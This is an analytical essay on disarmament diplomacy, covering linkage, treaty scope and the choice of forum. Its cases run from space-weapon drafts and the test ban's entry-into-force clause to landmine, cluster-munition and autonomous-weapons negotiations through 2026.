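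Older texts supported Iran's position. The Assembly's special session of 1978 had called for a treaty with exactly the scope Iran wanted, as both Egypt and Pakistan acknowledged. A ban on use alone also lets a state keep the weapons it has. But Iran voted against the whole resolution, including its call not to develop, produce or stockpile. It could have abstained, as Cuba did for similar reasons, so its vote makes it less likely that scope was its only concern.

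Egypt objected to the other boundary in the text, which separates radiological weapons from nuclear ones. Its delegate found it hard to support a ban on using radiological weapons while the nuclear powers refused any ban on using nuclear weapons, which are far worse. The clause that sets this boundary exempted American and Soviet arsenals in 1979 and those of all the nuclear powers in 2023.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December 2023 by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions. The resolution called for negotiations to begin in 2024, but the Conference on Disarmament did not begin them.

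### Where a space weapon has to be

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It doesn't forbid putting other weapons in orbit, or firing missiles at satellites from the ground. In February 2008 Russia and China submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament that would have closed the first gap and part of the second by having states promise not to place any weapon in outer space, and not to use or threaten force against objects there.

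The draft counted a device as a weapon in space only if it was in orbit or beyond. The 2014 revision also defined the use of force as deliberate damage to objects under the control of other states. A government could therefore have built anti-satellite missiles and tested them on its own satellites. China had done this in January 2007, a year before the first draft appeared, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. Russia did it in November 2021. But the draft would have forbidden the orbiting interceptors that American missile-defence planners had wanted since the 1980s.

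The United States made this objection in 2008 and again in 2014, and added that the draft had no means of verification. Russia and China thought verification could come later, in a protocol. The American complaint about ground-based weapons was accurate, but the same gap also left some American weapons outside the draft's limits. Within ten days of the draft's submission in 2008, an American warship shot down a failing spy satellite with an interceptor built for missile defence.

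The United States later sponsored a narrow definition of its own. In April 2022 it announced that it would stop destroying satellites in tests of missiles fired from the ground, sea or air. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to ask every state to do the same. Russia and China voted against. The appeal addressed the debris from such tests, which endangers every country's satellites, but did not limit the missiles themselves or anything in orbit. The United States had already shown in 2008 that its interceptor could hit a satellite, so it gave up little by not testing again.

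### The Security Council votes of 2024

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to be used against satellites from orbit. Russia denied it. The United States and Japan then brought a draft resolution to the Security Council that repeated the Outer Space Treaty's 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons for that purpose. The treaty does not limit development, so this call went further and would have applied to the alleged Russian programme before a launch.

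On 24 April Russia and China proposed an amendment calling on states to prevent "for all time" the placement of any weapons in space. It also covered the threat or use of force in space, from space against the Earth and from the Earth against objects in space. Seven members voted for it, seven voted against and Switzerland abstained, so it fell short of the nine votes it needed. Thirteen members then voted for the American and Japanese text, but China abstained and Russia vetoed it. On 20 May the Council voted on a Russian draft built around the wider language and again split seven to seven, with Switzerland abstaining.

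| Text | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Other weapons in orbit | Missiles against satellites from the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No placement | Not covered | Not covered |
| Russian-Chinese draft, 2008 and 2014 | No placement | No placement | No use against other states; building and testing allowed |
| Assembly appeal, 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | No destructive tests |
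| American-Japanese draft, April 2024 | No placement or development | Not covered | Not covered |
| Russian draft, May 2024 | No placement | No placement | No threat or use of force |

Neither side got its text, but each could blame the other for the failure. The veto doesn't prove that Russia had such a weapon, because Moscow could object to a resolution aimed at itself whether or not the accusation was true. But Russia had refused a call not to develop something it said it was not developing, and its stated reason was that the text ignored all other weapons in space. The American side had little reason to expect Russian support for a resolution that followed a public accusation, so it too may have valued the refusal. Neither side has opened the internal records that could settle the question.

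The narrow text had a practical justification, because a nuclear explosion in orbit damages satellites indiscriminately. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 disabled several satellites when very few were in orbit. The wider language also addressed a danger, because a conventional weapon in orbit could destroy an early-warning satellite, and the nuclear power that lost it might fear that a missile attack was coming. Russia was using a popular cause to deflect attention from an accusation, but five of the seven Council members that voted for its language had no space weapons to protect.

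According to the United Nations, in December 2024 the General Assembly passed its own resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, after rejecting two amendments. The Assembly also merged two rival working groups on space, one sponsored by Russia and the other by Britain, into a single group that can meet until 2028.

The American interest in a narrow definition became more concrete in January 2025, when President Trump ordered work on a missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit, which the Russian-Chinese draft would forbid. That autumn the First Committee supported confidence-building measures in space by 169 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to a United Nations transcript. In December the full Assembly voted 177 to 2, with one abstention, for a resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Israel and the United States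 voted against it, the United Nations reported. At the start of 2026 the working group had no treaty text that both sides would accept as a basis for negotiation.

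## Conditions brought in from other disputes

The quarrel over space weapons has also held up talks on other subjects. In the years around 2000, China would not let the Conference on Disarmament negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs unless it also negotiated on space weapons. This practice, called linkage, makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Linkage made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, and it has also helped keep the Conference from negotiating anything since 1996.

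### How an added subject changes the result

Negotiators can choose which subjects to discuss as well as what terms to offer. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analysed how adding or removing a subject can create terms that everyone would accept, destroy such terms, or let a strong party take more from a weak one. Adding or removing parties can have the same effects.

Suppose three states, A, B and C, decide by consensus. Each will accept any package that leaves it at least as well off as having no agreement, which counts as zero. A wants a treaty, X.

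| Package | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +3 | +1 | −1 | C blocks |
| Y alone | −1 | 0 | +2 | A blocks |
| Z alone | −4 | +1 | +3 | A blocks |
| X with Y | +2 | +1 | +1 | All accept |
| X with Z | −1 | +2 | +2 | A blocks |

X and Y would each fail alone, but together they leave all three states better off. X and Z would still fail together, but A would block them instead of C. If C refused X outright, A and B would blame C. C can instead offer to accept X together with Z, which A has to refuse. C has then stopped X, but A takes the blame. B may side with C, since B would gain from the larger package.

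C's request for Z could also be sincere, because X with Z is worth 2 to C and X with Y only 1. A can test this by offering Y or, if Z can be divided, part of Z. Adding half of Z to X would leave A with 1, B with 1.5 and C with 0.5, and any share of Z between a third and three quarters would leave nobody worse off than before. If C rejects all such offers, it may be holding out for more, but each rejection makes it more likely that C wants no agreement.

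In real negotiations, nobody can see the other side's figures. C can exaggerate its loss from X to get a larger concession, and B can then claim an objection of its own. Sebenius warned that adding subjects brings unforeseen complications and requires more information. A and B could also go ahead without C, but only if X is still worth having when C isn't bound by it.

### Fissile material and the question of existing stocks

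In 1993 the General Assembly called by consensus for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that explode in a nuclear bomb. The Conference on Disarmament asked Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador, to find a mandate that all its members could accept. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, describes scope as a crucial political issue in his consultations. Some governments wanted to ban only future production, while others wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks too.

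Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, proposed a mandate for a treaty "banning the production of fissile material". He recorded that some delegations thought this wording covered only future production, some thought it included past production, and some also wanted to discuss how states managed their material. All agreed that the mandate did not stop anyone from raising these subjects once talks began, which let them accept it without settling whether the treaty would cover existing stocks.

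A ban only on future production of fissile material would let every state keep the stock it had. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had large stocks and had stopped producing for weapons, so they would give up little. A state that thought it was behind a rival would have to stay behind.

The talks did not start in 1995, largely because non-aligned members also wanted a committee on nuclear disarmament. These members did not always agree on what counted as linking one issue to another. In August 1996 South Africa said it could not co-sponsor a working paper from the Group of 21, the Conference's non-aligned members, because the paper linked different disarmament issues. Mexico, a co-sponsor, replied that it would not have sponsored the paper if it had contained any such links (United Nations, 1996).

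A committee on fissile material finally met for a few weeks in 1998. The following year China began to insist on negotiations about space as well. Chinese diplomats argued that preventing an arms race in space was at least as urgent as banning the production of fissile material. They also worried that American missile defences, possibly based in orbit, would force China to build more warheads, which would take more fissile material. The two subjects therefore had a real military connection. The United States replied that there was no arms race in space and so nothing to negotiate.

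In August 2003 China dropped its condition and said it would accept discussions on space with no commitment to negotiate, but this did not produce an agreement. By then the United States was reviewing its position on fissile material, and in 2004 the Bush administration concluded that it was "not realistically possible" to verify the treaty in any meaningful way. The Acronym Institute regarded this as essentially a rejection of the Shannon mandate, which called for an effectively verifiable treaty.

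The Obama administration returned to supporting a verifiable treaty, and in May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work by consensus. The programme provided for negotiations on fissile material and for discussions on space, nuclear disarmament and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Like Y in the example, the discussions required little of the nuclear powers and gave the other states something. Pakistan joined the consensus but then refused to agree to the arrangements needed to start work.

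### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan's complaint was older than the 2009 programme. Mian and Nayyar (2010) quote an earlier ambassador, Munir Akram, as saying that his country could not agree to "freeze inequality" with India. The inequality began to look worse to Pakistan in 2008. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, exempted India but not Pakistan from its ban on nuclear trade with states that have not accepted international inspection of all their nuclear plants.

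On 19 January 2010 Pakistan blocked the Conference's agenda. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, wanted to add two subjects, one of them conventional arms control. *Pakistan Will Oppose the Fissile Materials Cut-Off Treaty at the Conference*, from the Indian research institute IDSA, described both as aimed directly at India. In February Akram told the Conference that banning only future production of fissile material would widen the gap between Pakistan's and India's stocks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Raises New Issues at Stalled CD*.

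Other members gave different answers, according to UN Geneva (2010). India said the Conference was not the place for regional and bilateral issues. Japan said it understood Pakistan's difficulties but disagreed that the treaty served only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, calling it an indispensable step towards disarmament as well. Germany accepted that many of the issues were connected and thought it important to understand how.

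Akram explained his position more fully in an October 2011 interview, Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*. He said India had been dividing its own uranium between power stations and weapons, and importing fuel for the power stations would let it use more of its own for weapons. He also doubted that inspections would stop India from diverting the imports. Pakistan therefore needed time to produce enough material for a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. He called the Shannon mandate "an eyewash" because the major powers had said informally that they would not include stocks. The mandate's ambiguity might have been acceptable in the late 1990s, he said, but not after India's exemption.

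The interviewer pointed out that independent estimates put the two countries' stocks at roughly the same level, so an early halt would help Pakistan if India was about to produce much more. Akram replied that Pakistan first had to reach a sufficient level. His candid answer suggests that Pakistan objected to the ban's timing at least as much as to its scope.

Akram also said Pakistan would join the negotiations, even under an ambiguous mandate, if the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave it the same exemption as India. The interviewer noted that this would do nothing to reduce India's stocks, but Akram said the principle of equal treatment mattered more. He knew that the exporters also decided by consensus and any one of them could refuse, so he could make the offer with little risk of having to honour it. Nobody tested the offer. Many exporters distrusted Pakistan because its leading nuclear engineer,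 A. Q. Khan, had sold weapons technology abroad, and an exemption would have weakened the trade rules they were trying to uphold.

Akram denied that Pakistan was stopping anyone else from making a treaty. He said that states that had already halted production could turn their halt into a treaty among themselves, and that India could join them. For those states, however, a treaty's main purpose was to bind countries still producing, including Pakistan. Akram was still giving the same reasons in Geneva in June 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014).

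### India and the test ban

India proposed an end to nuclear testing in 1954, before any other country. In 1993 it co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution calling for a comprehensive test ban, and the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating one in January 1994. Under the conference's mandate, the treaty was to help both prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and advance nuclear disarmament.

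India wanted the treaty tied more firmly to disarmament, and in January 1996 it proposed that the treaty enter into force only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that India thought a test ban would freeze weapons development at different levels and, without a timetable for disarmament, let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their lead.

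By August Indian diplomats were describing a more modest request. Prakash Shah, the ambassador to the United Nations, said India had asked only for a commitment in the preamble to eliminate nuclear weapons within a time-bound framework, with no date specified. India had either dropped the ten-year deadline or no longer counted its January proposal as a request. It also wanted the ban to cover laboratory methods of improving weapons, such as computer simulation and tests that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

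On 20 June the Indian ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, gave another reason. She said that India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes, openly or secretly, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). She argued that India could not accept limits on its own capability while other countries refused to give up their nuclear weapons. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, later called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban simply to keep its nuclear option, RFE/RL (1996) reported. He was right that India wanted to keep the option, but Ghose had said as much two months earlier.

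### The clause requiring 44 ratifications

A dispute over which states would have to ratify the treaty before it took effect prevented India from staying out and letting the others go ahead with it.

| Proposal | States that must ratify | Could India alone hold up the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1993 | Forty, including the five nuclear powers | No |
| Australia and Japan | A simple number, 60 or 30 | No |
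| Russia | Sixty-five, including every state with nuclear reactors or research programmes | Yes |
| Chairman's draft, 28 May 1996 | The 37 hosts of certain monitoring stations and laboratories | Yes |
| Chairman's paper, 20 June 1996 | The same, but after five years 75 ratifications could be enough | Only for five years |
| Final text | Forty-four named states | Yes |

Britain, China and Russia wanted to make sure they bound India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that already had nuclear weapons or could probably build them. Most other members preferred a more flexible formula. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula covering only these three and the five recognised nuclear powers. Many delegations disliked it, partly because it seemed to give the three a special status. Longer lists based on reactors or monitoring stations included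 the same eight states without singling them out.

The motives of the three governments are only partly clear. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, said that a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign, leaving India isolated. Some diplomats suspected that parts of the British government were retaliating against Washington. According to UNIDIR, a former American official recalled that Russia privately suggested a treaty among the five nuclear powers if the Conference failed. If he was right, Russia could have accepted a looser clause, but one official's memory is weak evidence.

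The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, put the list of monitoring hosts in his May draft because he feared that China and Russia would reject any text without a strict clause. He later said he had meant the list as a placeholder, but Russia had promptly declared it final. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, so the attempt to bind India left the treaty with fewer stations to detect tests. At a meeting that evening, Weston reportedly said India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony and would not give in to bullying.

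President Clinton raised the clause with the British prime minister, John Major, a day or two later, and London told Weston to be more flexible, but by then it was too late. On 28 June, his deadline, Ramaker replaced the list with one of 44 states, all members taking part in the enlarged Conference that also appeared on international lists of countries with nuclear reactors. If the treaty had not taken effect after three years, the states that had ratified could hold a conference on how to speed up its entry into force, but they could not waive the requirement.

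Several people had warned of this. The Mexican ambassador, Antonio de Icaza, told the Conference on 20 June that a single state could delay the treaty for reasons unrelated to testing. George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asian nuclear politics, wrote to the parties that if India was unlikely to join, making the treaty depend on India was "self defeating". Ghose said in July that any countries insisting on India's ratification did not want the treaty to enter into force.

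At a press conference on 30 August, Shah set out India's legal objection to the clause requiring 44 countries, including India, to ratify the treaty before it took effect (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). He said that states had the right to decide for themselves whether to join a treaty, and that the clause contained "an element of implied coercion". India had proposed copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications from any states, so that the treaty could take effect without India. The other negotiators refused, and in Shah's view they had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

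That proposal is good evidence that India did not set out to destroy the treaty. India's demand for a disarmament timetable looks more like a joker, since India knew that the nuclear powers would never agree to a timetable. Other non-aligned states became suspicious when the Indian delegation would not work with them on disarmament language for the preamble. Later reports suggest that Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who was prime minister for less than two weeks in May 1996, authorised nuclear tests but lost office before scientists could carry them out. The demand probably both expressed a position India had held for decades and gave it a respectable reason to keep its nuclear option open.

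### The block and the General Assembly

On 14 August Ramaker issued a revised text with one substantial change, made at China's request. At least thirty members of the treaty's executive council would now have to approve an inspection. The Indian press noticed that negotiators had reopened the text for a nuclear power but not for India. At the Conference, Ghose refused to let the text go to the General Assembly in any form, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). Munir Akram of Pakistan said that India had finally revealed its true intentions.

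On 22 August Australia bypassed the Conference and asked the Assembly to take up the same text. Its ambassador, Richard Butler, argued that India had gone beyond its "absolute right to agree or disagree" and had stopped others from proceeding (United Nations, 1996). Shah replied that the Conference worked by consensus and that Australia was evading that rule. He added that the nuclear powers had used the same rule to prevent a committee on nuclear disarmament, and that the majority that wanted one had not taken the matter to the Assembly.

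Butler's distinction between staying out and stopping others is fair, but under the treaty's text India could not stay out without stopping the treaty from taking effect. India's complaint about a double standard was also fair, though the treaty was nearly complete after more than two years of negotiation, while the disarmament committee did not yet exist.

The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Pakistan voted for it but said it would not sign until conditions in its region allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. The British theory had therefore failed with both India and Pakistan, which each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

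The Assembly's vote did not change the entry-into-force clause. The United States is also on the list of 44, and its Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates provisionally, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

UNIDIR contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which needed ratification by its three depositaries and any forty other states. It took effect in less than two years, and China and France joined in 1992. If its drafters had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968, it would probably never have entered into force.

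### The Middle East condition

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to run for 25 years, so its parties met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. Arab states, led by Egypt, were reluctant to agree while Israel remained outside the treaty with an undeclared nuclear arsenal. The United States, Russia and Britain therefore sponsored a resolution calling for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted it and extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

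This linkage made agreement possible, but the extension was immediate and permanent, while the zone was a goal with no deadline. Once the Arab states had agreed to the extension, there was little they could still withhold except their consent to the final documents of the review conferences held every five years.

At the 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Egypt and other Arab states obtained a promise of a 2012 regional conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place. The 2015 review conference's draft document would have required the UN Secretary-General to convene it by March 2016, but the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, blocked consensus. It called the deadline arbitrary and said that states in the region had to agree among themselves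 on the agenda and terms. Egypt replied that it had already waited twenty years for what it was promised in the 1995 bargain, and that the American condition gave Israel, which had not joined the treaty, a veto over the treaty's review.

The 2022 conference failed over another dispute. Russia objected to passages on the occupied Zaporizhzhia power station and called them political.

The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a paragraph faulting Iran. It expressed concern about states that broke their inspection agreements and stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the paragraph and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities,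 which were under international inspection.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records each side's explanation in its closing statement. The American delegate said that Iran denied inspectors access and had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose, and accused it of "holding Treaty members hostage". The Iranian delegate said that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked his country twice in less than eight months and were using the conference to distort the facts.

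Both demands concerned the treaty's own subject, so this was a weaker form of linkage than tying talks on fissile material to talks on space. The disputed sentence would have added little to Iran's existing duty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it would have singled out Iran in a document that did not blame the states that had bombed the country. The American concern about inspections also had support, since many other governments wanted the document to mention Iran's non-compliance.

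The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had tried to reach consensus by removing subjects from the draft. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, lists paragraphs that were cut from the last draft, including those on North Korea and on nuclear weapons stationed with allies. The five nuclear powers had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Each deletion met an objection but took out something that other states wanted. By the last day, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the conference adopted the document.

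Viet could have put the text to the conference and forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to reject it in public. He did not, and said that no state had blocked consensus because there had been no consensus to block. As a result, neither side had a clear refusal to use against the other, although the United States blamed Iran anyway.

The American delegation then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused. The Chinese delegate objected to a "selective approach" that took one part out of a package. Iran also opposed the proposal, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The paragraphs would have committed the nuclear powers to discussing their national reports with other states at the next conference, in 2031. Russia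 and China may not have wanted to accept that duty without the rest of the package.

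## The choice of forum and voting rule

When an objection blocks agreement in a consensus body, supporters can take the subject elsewhere, as Australia did when it moved the test ban from Geneva to the UN General Assembly in 1996. The major military powers take part in consensus bodies, where each of them can weaken or block the text. Supporters can write stronger rules in the General Assembly, or at a conference of governments that already accept the goal, but the powers they most want to bind will probably stay out.

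Whether a consensus treaty or a ban among willing states removes more weapons depends partly on who owns them. In a hypothetical group of ten states with 1,000 weapons, two together own 900 and will accept a cut of at most ten per cent, while the other eight together own 100 and would give up all of them. A consensus treaty could cut every state's weapons by ten per cent, removing 100. A ban among the eight would also remove 100. If the two reluctant states together owned only 500, the ban would remove 500 and the consensus treaty still only 100.

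The eight could also sign their ban and then negotiate the ten per cent cut with the other two. In the first case, the two treaties together would remove 190 weapons. The eight might refuse for fear that a weak second treaty would make the remaining 810 look legitimate. The figures also leave out the ban's possible effect on the two states outside it, which might find the weapon harder to sell or more embarrassing to use. Landmines and cluster munitions offer some evidence on both points.

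### Landmines in 1996 and 1997

By the early 1990s, anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them, were killing or maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting had ended. One of the original protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limited their use, and the parties met in Vienna in September 1995 to strengthen it. They could not agree there and finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

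Their amended protocol left mines legal. Every anti-personnel mine had to contain enough metal for a detector to find it, and mines laid outside marked and guarded areas had to self-destruct within 30 days. Governments could put off both requirements for up to nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia later did. But all three joined, as did the United States and India. The new rules also covered civil wars, which the old ones had not.

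Several dozen governments already wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the draft. Only governments that had endorsed the goal of a ban could take full part in the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997. The conference's rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

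The Clinton administration had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China were members, but the Conference never started talks on mines. American delegates then came to Oslo late and asked to keep mines in South Korea, delay some duties for nine years, exempt the anti-personnel mines packed with American anti-tank mines, and be able to withdraw during a war. In a consensus body, they could have blocked agreement until they got these terms. The other delegations in Oslo rejected them, and on 17 September the United States announced that it would not sign. The conference adopted the treaty the next day, and 122 states signed it in December.

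### Cluster munitions from 2006 to 2011

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Explosives that fail to go off can kill people years later. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used large numbers of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon, a CCW review conference rejected a proposal to negotiate limits on them. Norway responded by organising talks outside the convention, and in February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. That June the United States, which had opposed negotiations in the CCW, said it supported them. The timing suggests that the rival talks led the United States to accept the CCW as a forum for negotiations, though perhaps not to change its view of the weapon.

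In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, with terms that protected some of their own interests. Its definition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy, can find a single target and disarms itself when it fails. Several European armies had shells of this kind. The United States had stayed away from the talks, but its allies secured an article that lets parties fight alongside non-members that use cluster munitions.

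The CCW's parties returned to the subject in November 2011 with a looser draft. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones with a safeguard against leaving unexploded submunitions behind. The United States said it would have had to give up more than two million munitions immediately. On the last day about fifty states, most of them supporters of the 2008 convention, rejected the draft. They objected that it would be the first time a new treaty gave civilians less protection than an existing one.

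| Negotiation | Voting rule | Terms | United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mines protocol, 1996 | Consensus | Mines allowed if detectable; self-destruction outside marked areas | All joined |
| Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Complete ban on anti-personnel mines; stocks destroyed within four years | None joined |
| Cluster munitions convention, 2008 | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Ban on nearly all types; stocks destroyed within eight years | None joined |
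| CCW cluster draft, 2011 | Consensus | Ban on types made before 1980; up to twelve years' delay for others | Most would have accepted it, but it failed |

The supporters of a strong rule therefore used the consensus rule to block the draft, just as the major powers had used it in 2006. Their refusal lost a chance to bind owners of large stocks that had no intention of joining the stricter convention. It is less certain that the draft would have prevented much harm, since it would have kept most newer types legal for years even if they lacked a safeguard.

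### Non-members and withdrawals

More than 160 states eventually joined the Ottawa treaty, and more than 110 joined the cluster munitions convention. Britain, France and Germany, which all had sizeable stocks, joined both. Israel, the two Koreas and the five powers in the table stayed out of both.

Some non-members have behaved as if the treaties restrained them. American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and for more than two decades almost no government openly exported any. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, partly because of political pressure. But the United States banned mine exports in 1992 and Russia restricted its own in 1994, before the Ottawa treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused either decision. The public campaign that produced the treaty may have influenced both.

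The bans on mines and cluster munitions have been harder to uphold in war. Russia has used both weapons throughout its invasion of Ukraine. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions from July 2023 and anti-personnel mines from November 2024, even though Ukraine belonged to the Ottawa treaty banning such mines. The American government decided in 2008 to stop using most of its cluster munitions within ten years, but dropped the plan in 2017.

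Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the Ottawa treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw during a war, so it declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected.

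### Autonomous weapons in a consensus body

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The CCW's parties held expert meetings on such weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's main attraction was its membership, which includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

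Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018) reported that 26 of the 88 states taking part in UN talks in 2018 favoured a complete ban on combat robots. Russia considered existing law sufficient but was ready to accept a Franco-German political declaration on the human role in using these weapons. That proposal failed too. By the 2021 review conference, a majority of the parties wanted restrictions, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. The United States and Russia led the opposition, and the conference ended with a vague statement about considering possible measures.

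In November 2023 all the parties agreed on a mandate for the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). Like Shannon's mandate on fissile material, it let work begin by leaving the main disagreement open, in this case whether the rules would be legally binding.

The experts then argued about scope. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in a Stockholm research institute's yearbook, that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on covering only "lethal" weapons. Most other states wanted to drop the word because it might exclude weapons that injured people or destroyed property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, so that the definition would not accidentally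 include guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the rules too far.

A similar dispute arose over human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the laws of war already imply a duty to keep weapons under human control and judgement. The American delegation considered control and judgement useful ways of complying with the law but denied that the law required them. On this view, a new text could recommend human control without creating a duty that states could later be accused of breaking.

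### The turn to the General Assembly

Austria and its co-sponsors took the issue of lethal autonomous weapons to the General Assembly in 2023. The Russian delegate objected that their resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Supporters of the Geneva talks had reason to worry about duplication, but Russia could also block decisions in Geneva, which it could not do in the Assembly.

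| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Votes against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | The experts should finish their text with negotiations in view |
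| First Committee, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations on rules |

The sponsors strengthened their request from year to year and lost almost no votes. At first they made concessions to keep the support of the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the 2024 resolution did not call for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them. The United States then voted for the resolution. A year later it voted against a fairly mild text, which Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. After that, the sponsors had less reason to make concessions.

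Changing the forum also widened the subject. The CCW deals with the laws of war, but at the New York consultations in May 2025 delegates from 96 states could also discuss police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Bruun and colleagues found that most states still saw the New York talks as a supplement to those in Geneva.

The First Committee also voted on two wider resolutions in autumn 2025. The first, from the Netherlands and South Korea, called for governments to exchange views on military uses of AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the vote as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, while *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives 163 in favour. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The American delegation had supported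 a similar text in 2024, but now said this one could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

That was a strong claim to make about a resolution whose main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva. It makes more sense as an objection to what such meetings might lead to. Klare links the objection to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and to the technology industry's dislike of international controls.

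Mexico proposed the other resolution, on the use of AI in systems for commanding nuclear forces. It demands human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. France and Britain joined Argentina, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States in voting against. In December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

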